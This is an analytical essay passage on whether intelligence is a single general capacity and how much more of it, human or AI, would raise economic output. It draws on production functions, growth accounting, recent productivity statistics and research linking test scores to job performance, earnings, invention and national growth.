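Systems that learned mostly from text can thus do much in a domain far from text, which is evidence that their abilities are general. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra, which came first on RoboDojo, did very well on tasks that needed "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths. RoboDojo has 42 tasks, and a couple more that needed precision might have put another model first. Any weighting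 of tasks would rank Einstein above a toddler, but here the weighting can decide which model comes first.

How well a model controls a robot also depends on the equipment between them. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already carry out movements. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. The same model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with better software, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Baumann and Gloor's argument about lions and weapons therefore applies to machines as well, because what a system can achieve in a test depends partly on its tools.

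AI systems' abilities are also uneven on tasks done on a screen. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly changed models' scores.

A bottleneck would explain the failures with laundry and dishes. If the robot can't grip a shirt, better planning won't get it into the machine, so a general improvement in reasoning could do almost nothing for some tasks. A strong common factor doesn't rule out such gaps either, since a weakness that all the models share wouldn't show up in it.

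### The case against intelligence as a yardstick

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, who set out the realist and pluralist views of intelligence, have also argued that AI developers should stop trying to measure it. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that intelligence benchmarks fail to predict how useful a model is. For example, models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on practical tasks such as coding and picking out names in a text.

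Their evidence is two charts of scores, and it is easy to find models that two tests rank differently, even when the tests are closely related. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 will still rank nearly a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders. That share is higher when only the leading models are compared, because their scores are close together.

Larger datasets don't support the general claim. The ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* include tests of both "intelligence" and practical ability, and each loads above 0.76 on the same factor. If nothing else connects them, any two should correlate at 0.58 or more, so a model's score on one helps predict its scores on the others. The narrower claim about ARC-AGI and people's votes could still be right, since voters may reward a pleasant tone, which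 has little to do with solving problems.

Dhar and colleagues would replace intelligence with generality, which they define as average performance over the tasks a model is likely to meet. This is close to what a buyer wants to know, but someone has to decide which tasks are likely, so the measure needs weights just as Legg and Hutter's does. To reward models that succeed consistently up to some level of difficulty and then fail, they add a second measure, the reciprocal of how widely a model's successes spread over easy and hard tasks. Oddly, this makes a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder eight times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 8.

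They also argue that evaluators don't need to assume that a shared intelligence underlies a model's performance. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares for only two of the sports and fails at the third. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the thought experiment assumes that the sports make incompatible demands. The third trains for all three and succeeds, having found a representation that "transfers flexibly across all tasks". But if what a robot learns about one sport helps it with the others, the sports do share something. The example counts against a single hidden quantity, but it doesn't rule out a common cause with several parts.

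## Intelligence as one input to economic production

Even if one capacity lay behind all of a mind's abilities, we still wouldn't know how many more cars a country could make with more of it. Making cars takes both steel and people who know how to use it.

### What goes into a car

A carmaker needs much more than a design, but most of the other things also contain the results of earlier thinking:

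| Input | What earlier thinking contributed | What else it took |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nearly all of it | Prototypes and crash tests |
| Materials | Ways to make steel, glass and rubber | Ore, sand and oil |
| Machines | Their designs | Metal, and older machines to shape it |
| Energy | Generators and power grids | Coal, wind or sunlight |
| Suppliers | Shared standards for parts | Factories and staff of their own |
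| Skilled hands | The methods that instructors teach | Hands, and years of practice |
| Law | Rules about property and contracts | Courts, and people who obey them |
| Finance | Accounting and insurance | Savers willing to spend less now |
| Past experience | Explanations of what went wrong | The cars that broke down |

Thinking went into every row, but intelligence isn't their common cause in the sense that changing it now would change them all. If every engineer and lawyer became twice as able overnight, the factory would open in the morning with the same presses, stock of steel and bank balance. Earlier thinking helped to produce these, and so contributed indirectly to the car, but nobody can go back and improve it. Farming also contributed indirectly to every row, because everyone who designed a press or drafted a contract had to eat.

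However, differences in thinking might explain why humans have cars and chimpanzees don't, while farming can't, because both species have food. The Romans could think as well as we can but had no cars, so the car's origins are better evidence that intelligence explains differences between species than that it explains differences between countries or centuries.

Designs also differ from the other inputs because they aren't used up. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defined a resource as something that can serve several goals but is no longer available for one after we spend it on another. Steel fits this definition, but a design doesn't, because the same design can be used for every car. If a design costs $2 billion, it adds $2,000 to the cost of each of a million cars but only $200 to each of ten million. This reuse favours intelligence, because an improvement that an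 engineer thinks of once can go into every car.

### Thinking in a production function

The table can't show how much output would rise now with more thinking. Hanson proposed using a production function, a formula for output in terms of inputs, for questions like this. He wanted to look at its partial derivatives, each of which is the rate at which output rises when one input rises and the others stay the same.

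Yudkowsky replied that a partial derivative also divides an output by a resource, and asked whether it was much less naive than his own ratio. It is, because it measures how much output changes when a resource is added and the others stay fixed. Suppose a factory with ten engineers makes 1,000 cars a day and uses all the steel it can get. Dividing total output by the number of engineers gives 100 cars per engineer, but an eleventh engineer might add none.

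The simplest useful example has two equally weighted inputs, thinking and everything else. Both start at 1, and so does output:

output = (½ × thinking^r + ½ × everything else^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to everything else, producers will use about σ per cent more of it relative to everything else. When σ is 1, r is zero and the formula becomes the square root of the product of thinking and everything else.

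Suppose thinking increases tenfold and everything else stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and output is 1 / (½ × 1/10 + ½) = 1/0.55, or 1.82. The last column below assumes that each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output.

| σ | Output with 10 times the thinking | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling | Thinking's share of costs at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.998 | 2 | 9% |
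| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | None | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | None | 76% |

The amount of thinking is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from substitution. Even if we knew exactly how intelligent a population had become, we couldn't tell from that alone whether its output would double or grow without limit.

When σ is below 1, the other inputs limit how far more thinking can raise output. If σ is 0.5 and thinking increases tenfold, an extra unit of the other inputs adds a hundred times as much output as an extra unit of thinking. But the limit can be very high. Output can rise to at most 2 times its starting level when σ is 0.5, 16 times when σ is 0.8 and 512 times when σ is 0.9. So the fact that thinking can't fully replace steel doesn't show that more thinking would add little.

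The example also assumes a unit of thinking, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could supply in 2008. It is clear what "ten times as many engineers" means, but nobody has a scale for measuring whether one engineer thinks ten times as well as another.

### The unexplained remainder

Economists can't observe thinking directly, so they usually explain growth by starting with inputs they can count. In growth accounting, they multiply the growth of each input by its share of total costs and subtract the results from the growth of output. The part left over is the growth of total factor productivity:

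output growth = capital's share × capital growth + labour's share × labour growth + total factor productivity growth

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that the output of American businesses outside farming grew by 2.6 per cent in 2025. Capital grew by 2.7 per cent and labour by 1.1 per cent. Together the two inputs grew by 1.7 per cent, which implies shares of roughly 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour. Total factor productivity grew by the remaining 0.8 per cent, allowing for rounding.

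The economist Moses Abramovitz called this remainder a measure of our ignorance. It combines new technology, better management, economies of scale, the movement of workers and money to more productive firms, and any errors in the other figures. The shares come from market prices, so Yudkowsky's complaint about stupid hedge funds applies to them too.

"Intelligence" can become a name for a similar remainder. Someone explaining why humans outdo other animals might list hands, tools and large groups, then credit intelligence with whatever those don't explain. The word is harmless as a label for an open question, but it doesn't answer it.

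Remainders shrink as people measure more. Besides counting hours of work, the bureau adjusts for changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce, which contributed about 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025. Without that adjustment, the remainder would have been about 1.2 per cent instead of 0.8. A better measure of skill, such as test scores, might shrink it further.

The remainder also doesn't measure the contribution of thinking, because the bureau counts a lot of thinking as capital. Research, software, films and books come under intellectual property, which supplied 1.6 points of the 2.7 per cent growth in capital in 2024. The remainder also changes faster than intelligence could. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), it grew by 3.9 per cent in 2021 and fell by 1.1 per cent in 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing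 industries in 2023.

Calling the remainder intelligence also assumes, less obviously, that a shortage of other inputs never limits the gains from more intelligence. This is because total factor productivity multiplies the whole formula for output, so doubling it doubles output whatever the other inputs are. In the two-input example, thinking is inside the formula, and doubling it may raise output much less. Forecasts can therefore differ greatly depending on where in the formula the forecaster puts intelligence.

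### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treated intelligence as a factor of production. He proposed that economists ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon, just as they ask about the marginal returns to labour, land and capital. He explained that more of one factor may add little when another is lacking, as when an air force has extra pilots but no planes left.

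He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people and laws, and the laws of physics. A carmaker could run into all five. Paint takes time to weather, a new battery has no record of how it ages, and nobody can predict every traffic jam. Regulators have to approve the car, and no engine can run without wasting some heat.

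Amodei rejects both the view that a superior mind would transform the world in days and the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks the other factors would severely limit these copies at first, but that over time the copies would increasingly find ways around most of the limits, except physical laws.

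"Marginal returns" can be high or low, but Amodei has also made the stronger claim that they diminish. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes an interview in which he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some things than 100 million geniuses.

Diminishing returns to thinking don't imply a limit on output. In the two-input example, an extra unit of thinking is worth 0.5 at the start. After thinking has risen tenfold, an extra unit is worth about 0.02 if σ is 0.5, 0.16 if σ is 1 and 0.33 if σ is 2. Returns diminish in all three cases, but output has an upper limit only when σ is 0.5. To show that a Machine God would add little, Amodei would need evidence about how easily thinking can replace other inputs in a given field.

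Yudkowsky thinks the key issue in an intelligence explosion is the returns a mind gets from improving its own thinking. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says he expects AI to help build better AI but thinks diminishing returns will make the effect smaller than many people imagine. A commenter on LessWrong's *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he gives no reason for AI progress to stop near the level of the best humans, and expected AIs that were radically smarter, faster and more numerous. Diminishing returns could slow progress, but they don't explain why it would stop at a human level.

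### A horsepower explosion

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that calling the coming change an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Physical power increased enormously, but farming, transport, law and finance also developed and people moved to cities, and these changes may have mattered as much. Besiroglu expects very smart AI to be one of many factors.

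The comparison with horsepower is a good objection to treating intelligence as the whole explanation, but it doesn't make intelligence a mere label, since horsepower is a real quantity that mills, pumps and locomotives all used. The comparison is also imperfect, because people drafted laws and reorganised farms by thinking, and a steam engine could do neither. More intelligence might therefore speed up changes like these too, which more horsepower could do only indirectly.

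Besiroglu and his colleague Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they do expect explosive economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, gave three reasons it might happen. An AI workforce could grow rapidly, many tasks could be automated quickly, and a workforce that expands with investment could bring back increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

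This argument relies on many more workers, not on one enormously intelligent mind. If thinking and everything else both rise tenfold in the two-input example, output rises tenfold whatever the elasticity, and by more with increasing returns. AIs that could build and run factories would increase both inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments, including production bottlenecks and regulation, either of which could prevent the second input from growing as fast as the first.

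Bottlenecks also occur inside a single job. Erdil told Patel that booking flights and hotels takes up only a small part of a travel agent's work, although people think of it as what agents do. If an agent spends a fifth of her time on bookings and an AI does them instantly, she can serve at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many customers. Making the AI a thousand times better at booking would not raise that limit.

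### How fast organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI's capabilities. They disagree with people who expect a superintelligence to simply remove bottlenecks, and with people who treat today's professions and institutions as fixed and insist that technology fit around them.

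Medicine is their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but think the analysis should start there, with how to make trials faster. In terms of the two-input example, they want people to work on everything else because thinking is becoming plentiful.

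They offer Amodei's essay as an example of the view that superintelligence will overcome bottlenecks by itself. This is a little unfair, since the essay lists the bottlenecks, including the bureaucracy around clinical trials. Amodei and his critics agree that thinking needs other inputs, but disagree about how long a highly capable AI would take to get around a shortage of them and who would do most of that work.

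A feature in the International Monetary Fund's magazine (IMF 2025) supports the slower estimate. It argues from the history of steam, electricity and computing that AI's full economic impact will take time. That history is useful for judging how long people take to rebuild factories and learn new methods, but it may be a poor guide to what a more capable AI would do, because none of those technologies could plan its own adoption.

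Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that in safety-critical areas, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic that warned hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals were right to be cautious because the tool didn't work well enough, so the example is weaker evidence that institutions would hold back an AI that did work, though they would still need time to find out that it did.

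In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said this framework would hold unless there was a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, no milestone a company reached in its lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Ways round a bottleneck

People who expect faster change reply that a capable enough mind will find ways round bottlenecks. For example, the United States lost most of its natural rubber supply in 1942, when Japan occupied South-East Asia, and within about three years it was making most of its rubber synthetically. However, the switch took new factories, a great deal of public money and several years of work, as well as chemistry.

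This kind of success can appear in the production function in two ways. A new method can raise σ by making it easier to substitute thinking for whatever was scarce, or people can use thinking to produce more of everything else. If σ is 0.5 and thinking has risen tenfold, doubling everything else raises output from 1.82 to 1 / (0.05 + 0.25) = 3.33 and the ceiling from 2 to 4. The ceiling therefore applies only while everything else stays the same, which is a fair assumption for a car factory over an afternoon but not over twenty years.

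*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might increase the other inputs to production. First, AIs would direct human workers, making them more productive. Fully autonomous factories would then make robots, including the robots needed to build more factories, and nanotechnology might follow. Davidson and Hadshar expect this industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly. Its speed depends largely on how long a stock of robots takes to double. A thousandfold increase in these inputs would take about ten years if they doubled every year, and about a century if they doubled every ten years.

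The reply is right that bottlenecks aren't permanent, but the words "capable enough" can make it impossible to test. If a very able mind failed to get round a shortage of copper, we could say that it wasn't capable enough. A useful forecast has to name the bottleneck and give a time. For example, people could check a prediction that within five years AI will halve the time it takes to build a car plant.

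### Productivity in 2026

AI's capabilities have risen sharply, so economic statistics ought to offer some evidence. These are growth rates for American businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Period | Output per hour, % a year | Total factor productivity, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
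| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, but more slowly than in the early 2000s, whether measured by output per hour or total factor productivity. Output per hour has grown no faster than it did in the 1990s. The improvement since 2019 is hard to attribute to AI, because the period starts three years before ChatGPT came out and includes the pandemic. Growth also slowed in 2025, even though AI kept improving. The total factor productivity figures end in 2025, so they can't reflect AI systems released since.

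Quartz (2026) reports that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, revised from 0.8. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives 2.1 per cent for the second quarter, revised from 1.4, and a preliminary 3.6 per cent for the third. Productivity in the third quarter was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year before, close to its average growth since 2019. In manufacturing, it grew at a rate of 0.3 per cent that quarter. This would fit AI helping offices before factories, but one quarter's figures are too unsettled to show it.

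Some firms report much larger gains in a few small teams. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) writes that executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively often tell him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive. They say the company as a whole has not seen a similar surge, and has instead had infighting and trouble coordinating the work. Mollick attributes this to AI labs building their systems for one person at a time, which leaves a company of 10,000 people with 10,000 private AI accounts.

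That may be right, but arithmetic explains part of the gap. If a company of 10,000 has five such teams of three, and each becomes ten times as productive, the company's total output rises by only 1.4 per cent, even if nothing gets in their way. If they become a hundred times as productive, it rises by 15 per cent, which should be visible. The stories come from executives, not measurements, so we can't tell whether ten or a hundred is closer to the truth.

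Surveys show the same pattern. *The Leadership Challenge In AI Transformation* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, cites a McKinsey report in which 44 per cent of organisations were extending AI across the whole business, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. It also cites a PwC survey in which only 12 per cent of chief executives said that AI had both cut their costs and raised their revenue. That figure excludes firms that achieved only one of the two. The article suggests a plausible reason for disappointing results. A team might draft a business proposal in minutes with AI, then wait as long as before for colleagues to review and approve it.

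Together, these figures count against the idea that rising AI capability immediately raises output, but they can't show why it hasn't. Productivity would grow modestly if thinking were a poor substitute for other inputs, if it were a good substitute but firms were slow to reorganise, or if AI were less useful at work than in tests. Ordinary yearly variation could also obscure a real effect. If AI let a tenth of the economy produce 10 per cent more within a year, national productivity would rise by about 1 per cent, and growth in total factor productivity has varied by more than that from one year to the next.

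Some of what AI produces hardly counts as economic output. Mollick mentions that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, when betting markets had not expected a proof until 2035. The proof is an enormous achievement, but it added almost nothing to GDP because nobody sells it.

The share of costs spent on thinking would be better evidence about substitution. As thinking becomes cheap and plentiful, that share should shrink if σ is below 1 and grow if σ is above 1. No published series measures it. Labour's share of American output is an imperfect proxy, because wages pay for lifting and nursing as well as thinking, and much of the income from AI goes to the owners of capital. Labour's share fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947.

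## How well measured ability predicts what people and countries produce

There is no unit of thinking to put into a production function, but scores on mental tests are a rough substitute. Researchers have compared people's scores with their job performance, pay and patents, and countries' average scores with their economic growth. Nearly all the correlations are positive, but researchers still disagree about how large they are.

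### Job performance

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring and estimated that general mental ability correlates with job performance at 0.51. The average correlation in the underlying studies was about 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51.

Most of the studies measured performance with supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often rate the same person differently. If their ratings correlate at 0.60, dividing the observed correlation of 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives an estimate of 0.36 for the correlation with error-free ratings.

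The other correction is for range restriction. Employers turn weak applicants away, so scores vary less among employees than among everyone who might do the job, and a narrower spread of scores lowers the correlation. The usual formula is

corrected correlation = U × *r* / √(1 + *r*²(U² − 1))

where *r* is the correlation among employees and U is the wider spread divided by the narrower one. Hunter estimated that employees' scores had only 67 per cent of the spread found in the whole workforce. That makes U about 1.5 and raises 0.36 to 0.50.

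Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that psychologists had been making this correction far too large. If an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores among those hired is 60 per cent of the spread among all applicants. But researchers often test existing employees, whom employers chose in some other way. If the employer used an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the spread stays at 90 per cent or more as long as the employer hires at least one applicant in ten.

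*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80 per cent of the studies tested existing employees. It estimates the correlation at 0.31, without the correction for range and starting from a slightly lower average. It also cites an analysis of 113 studies from this century that found 0.23. The last column below gives the chance that the higher scorer of two random people does the job better, assuming scores and performance follow bell curves.

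| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variation in performance | Higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Studies from this century | 0.23 | 5% | 57% |

Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, defend the older figure. Much of the early evidence comes from a test that American unemployment offices used to refer jobseekers to employers. Those jobseekers came from the whole workforce, so Cucina and Hayes think Hunter was right to compare employees with the whole workforce. They add that studies of applicants and studies of existing employees found nearly the same uncorrected correlations, 0.23 and 0.21, which suggests that the range of scores had narrowed about equally in both. Hunter, Schmidt and Le had argued in 2006 that earlier estimates were about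 25 per cent too low. But Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, agree with Sackett's group that the correction was too large, because it used national norms instead of the spread of scores among recent local applicants.

Which spread of ability is right depends partly on the question. An employer wants to know how well a test will distinguish between applicants, but measuring how much ability matters to a whole economy means considering everyone who could work in it. An estimate that is too high for hiring could therefore be about right for the economy, if Hunter's figure of 67 per cent, which Sackett and his colleagues consider implausible, is accurate.

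How researchers measure performance matters as much as the correction. Cucina and Hayes reanalysed older studies, some of which measured performance by supervisors' ratings and others by hands-on tests, in which people were watched doing parts of the job. Before any correction for range, ability correlated at 0.27 with the ratings and at 0.49 with the hands-on tests. Sackett and colleagues reply that people try harder when watched, so such tests show what workers can do rather than what they usually do. That seems fair, but supervisors' ratings also depend on how well the worker gets on with the supervisor. To judge how much people are able to produce, I would give more weight to the hands-on tests.

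Ability predicts learning more reliably than it predicts ratings. Across ten US Navy training schools with 26,097 trainees, it correlated at about 0.55 with training performance. Sackett and colleagues agree that ability is the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, though nobody has yet checked the training figures for the same overcorrection. This pattern fits Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to look at how much a system learns rather than how much it knows.

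The 0.31 estimate is an average, and the correlation between measured ability and job performance varies widely between workplaces. It should fall between 0.13 and 0.49 in about 80 per cent of them. Some of that variation may come from differences between the jobs, and *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* criticises Sackett's group for not accounting for how complex each job was.

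### Earnings

Pay is an imperfect measure of what somebody produces, because it also depends on bargaining and luck. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,387 Swedish men (Fortune, 2023) with their scores on a test for compulsory military service. Average ability rose with wages up to about 600,000 kronor (roughly €60,000) a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them.

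An average of 115 among top earners is about what we would expect if ability and pay follow bell curves and correlate at 0.4. The top 1 per cent of earners average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in pay, so they should average about 0.4 × 2.67, or 1.07, above it in ability. The levelling off near the top is the more important finding, because under the same model ability should still be rising there, from 0.7 for the top tenth of earners to 1.07 for the top 1 per cent.

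The Swedish finding that ability levels off among top earners may not hold up. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that the relation gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at the earnings of able people or the ability of high earners. The Swedish study also covered only men, only Sweden and only cognitive skills, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) points out. Keuschnigg and his colleagues suggest that family resources or luck are more likely than ability to explain extreme success, but their data don't rule out other explanations, such as ambition or skill with people.

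Even if pay does level off at high levels of ability, that wouldn't show that extra ability stops being useful. A scientist whose discovery makes other people rich may earn no more than an average lawyer.

### Invention and research

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. It gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which most people take at about 17, and followed the top 1 per cent of their age group for decades. Participants in the top quarter of that 1 per cent later earned more doctorates, published more scientific papers and held more patents than those in the bottom quarter. Extra ability therefore seems to help in research even among unusually able people.

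But the scores left most of the differences unexplained. In 2013 Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and colleagues studied the patents and publications of 563 participants. Mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation. Spatial ability scores accounted for almost 8 per cent more, so one overall score would have missed information that helped predict what the participants produced.

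Family background matters too. In both the United States and Finland, children of the richest parents are about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the poorest. Chetty, Bell and colleagues (2017) linked patents to tax records and school tests in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* and found that differences in mathematics scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of the gap in invention between richer and poorer children. Children who grew up near inventors in a particular technology were also more likely to invent in that technology. General ability can't explain that pattern, because it would help with any technology.

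Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Education and Invention*, studied 1.45 million Finns, of whom 9,844 became inventors. Only 6 per cent of the whole group had a parent with a master's degree, compared with 19 per cent of the male inventors and 24 per cent of the female ones. After the economists accounted for parents' education, parents' income mattered much less to whether someone became an inventor.

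Educated parents might simply pass on more ability, so to isolate the effect of their education, Aghion and colleagues used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. Finland was then opening new universities, partly in places that politicians had chosen rather haphazardly, so some people got degrees because a university happened to open nearby. Having a parent with a master's degree raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor by about 3.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.67 per cent. This estimate applies only to families in which distance decided whether a parent got a degree. The effect became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the 1970s.

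The results were similar for a group of men whose IQ the army had tested, so differences in inherited ability probably don't explain them. But in a 2017 paper, the same economists found that IQ predicted who would invent even among brothers close in age, who share most of their family background. They also found that IQ made more difference for sons of richer fathers. So an able child from a poor family is less likely to invent than an equally able child from a richer one, and a country can leave some of its ability unused.

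### Von Neumann

People who think ability makes an enormous difference often point to John von Neumann (1903–1957). He helped give quantum mechanics a rigorous basis, co-founded game theory, described the design that most computers still follow, and worked on the implosion method for the atomic bomb. In Baumann and Gloor's conversation about lions, one of them said that von Neumann achieved far more than anyone could have with an average brain.

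Von Neumann's range is evidence against the idea that physics, economics and computing each need a separate talent. But all four achievements were largely mathematical, so his range was narrower than a list of fields suggests. He is also only one person, and famous partly for his versatility, so his example can't show how often different talents go together, which correlations across thousands of people measure.

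Vinding agrees that von Neumann was a mathematical genius, but objects to putting accomplishments and intelligence on a single axis. Von Neumann reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union immediately, and Vinding doubts that putting him in charge would have been a good way to take over the world. He suggests looking at the brains of politicians such as Putin or Trump instead. This is a good argument against a single scale but a weaker one against a shared capacity, because one alarming opinion is poor evidence of how well von Neumann could handle politics. Von Neumann advised the American government for years and became a member of its Atomic Energy Commission.

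### Test scores and economic growth

The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared growth in 50 countries from 1960 to 2000 with average scores on international tests of mathematics and science. Initial income and years of schooling together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in growth. Adding test scores raised this to about three quarters. Countries whose students scored one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. Over 40 years, that difference makes a country about 2.2 times as rich as it would otherwise have been.

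Garett Jones, another economist, argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average score matters much more than a person's own. An extra IQ point goes with only about 1 per cent higher wages. Jones and Joel Schneider estimated that individual productivity differences of this size could explain about a sixth of the world's income inequality. But an extra point in a country's average score goes with a much larger percentage rise in its income, so Jones looked for ways people benefit from the ability of those around them.

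He proposed five. People who score higher tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for machines and buildings. They also cooperate more. In experiments at American universities, students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average SAT score. They are more likely to support policies that help markets work. They can also run production processes in which one mistake ruins the product. Finally, people tend to copy those around them, which strengthens the other four effects. Someone with thrifty neighbours, for example, will probably save more too.

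Suppose a delicate production process has ten steps, each done by a different worker who gets it right 95 per cent of the time. About 60 per cent of the products will work (0.95^10). If one worker improves to 97 per cent, output rises by 2 per cent. If all ten do, 74 per cent of the products will work and output rises by 23 per cent. If each of the ten instead made a one-step product alone, the same improvement would raise their total output by only 2 per cent.

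The international data are much weaker than these arguments. Jones relied partly on national IQ estimates that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen collected. Some of these estimates came from tiny or unsuitable samples. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish institution for people with developmental disabilities. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average more than ten points higher than Lynn and Vanhanen's. Such scores depend heavily on schooling and health, so they don't measure what a population could achieve in better conditions.

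Income can also raise test scores, because richer countries can afford better schools, food and medicine. Institutions affect how much a country produces, independently of test scores. The people of North and South Korea were much alike when the countries separated, yet South Koreans are now many times richer. When Hanushek and Woessmann took account of property rights and openness to trade, the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in test scores on annual growth fell from about 2 percentage points to about 1.3. Over 40 years, the smaller effect makes a country 1.65 times as rich as it would otherwise be, instead of 2.2 times.

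Another difficulty is that many of the tests took place late in the period whose growth they were supposed to explain. Hanushek and Woessmann answered that scores from before the mid-1980s also predicted later growth. But in 2017 Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye found that scores predicted growth much less well in the years after the tests than in the original period.

Hanushek and Woessmann's best evidence on causes comes from immigrants to the United States. Immigrants educated in countries with high test scores earned more than those educated in countries with low scores. Immigrants from the same countries who went to American schools showed no such pattern. Everyone in the comparison worked under American institutions, so the skills people brought with them must have made some difference to their pay.

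I think what people learn at school raises their productivity and probably their country's growth, though by an uncertain amount. Given the objections, we can't rely on rankings of countries by IQ, or on any precise figure for how much more a nation's average score matters than a person's own. The remaining results concern mathematics and science that children learned from other people, so they support cumulative culture as an explanation at least as well as general ability.

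### Beyond the human range

All of these figures describe differences among humans. Yudkowsky made this point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* by asking about paying a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. If each IQ point adds 1 per cent to wages, a chimpanzee scoring 100 points below the average person should earn 1/1.01^100, or 37 per cent, of the average wage. In fact, nobody would hire it to run the fund at any wage. The 1 per cent figure comes from people who can all talk, follow instructions and understand what money is, so it doesn't measure the value of having those abilities.

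Humans are a narrow sample of possible minds, just as employees are a narrow sample of the workforce, so range restriction applies here too, on a much larger scale. The correction formula works for employees only if performance keeps rising with ability at the same rate outside the sample. Psychologists can check that by hiring some applicants with low scores, but they can't check it for minds unlike any human's.

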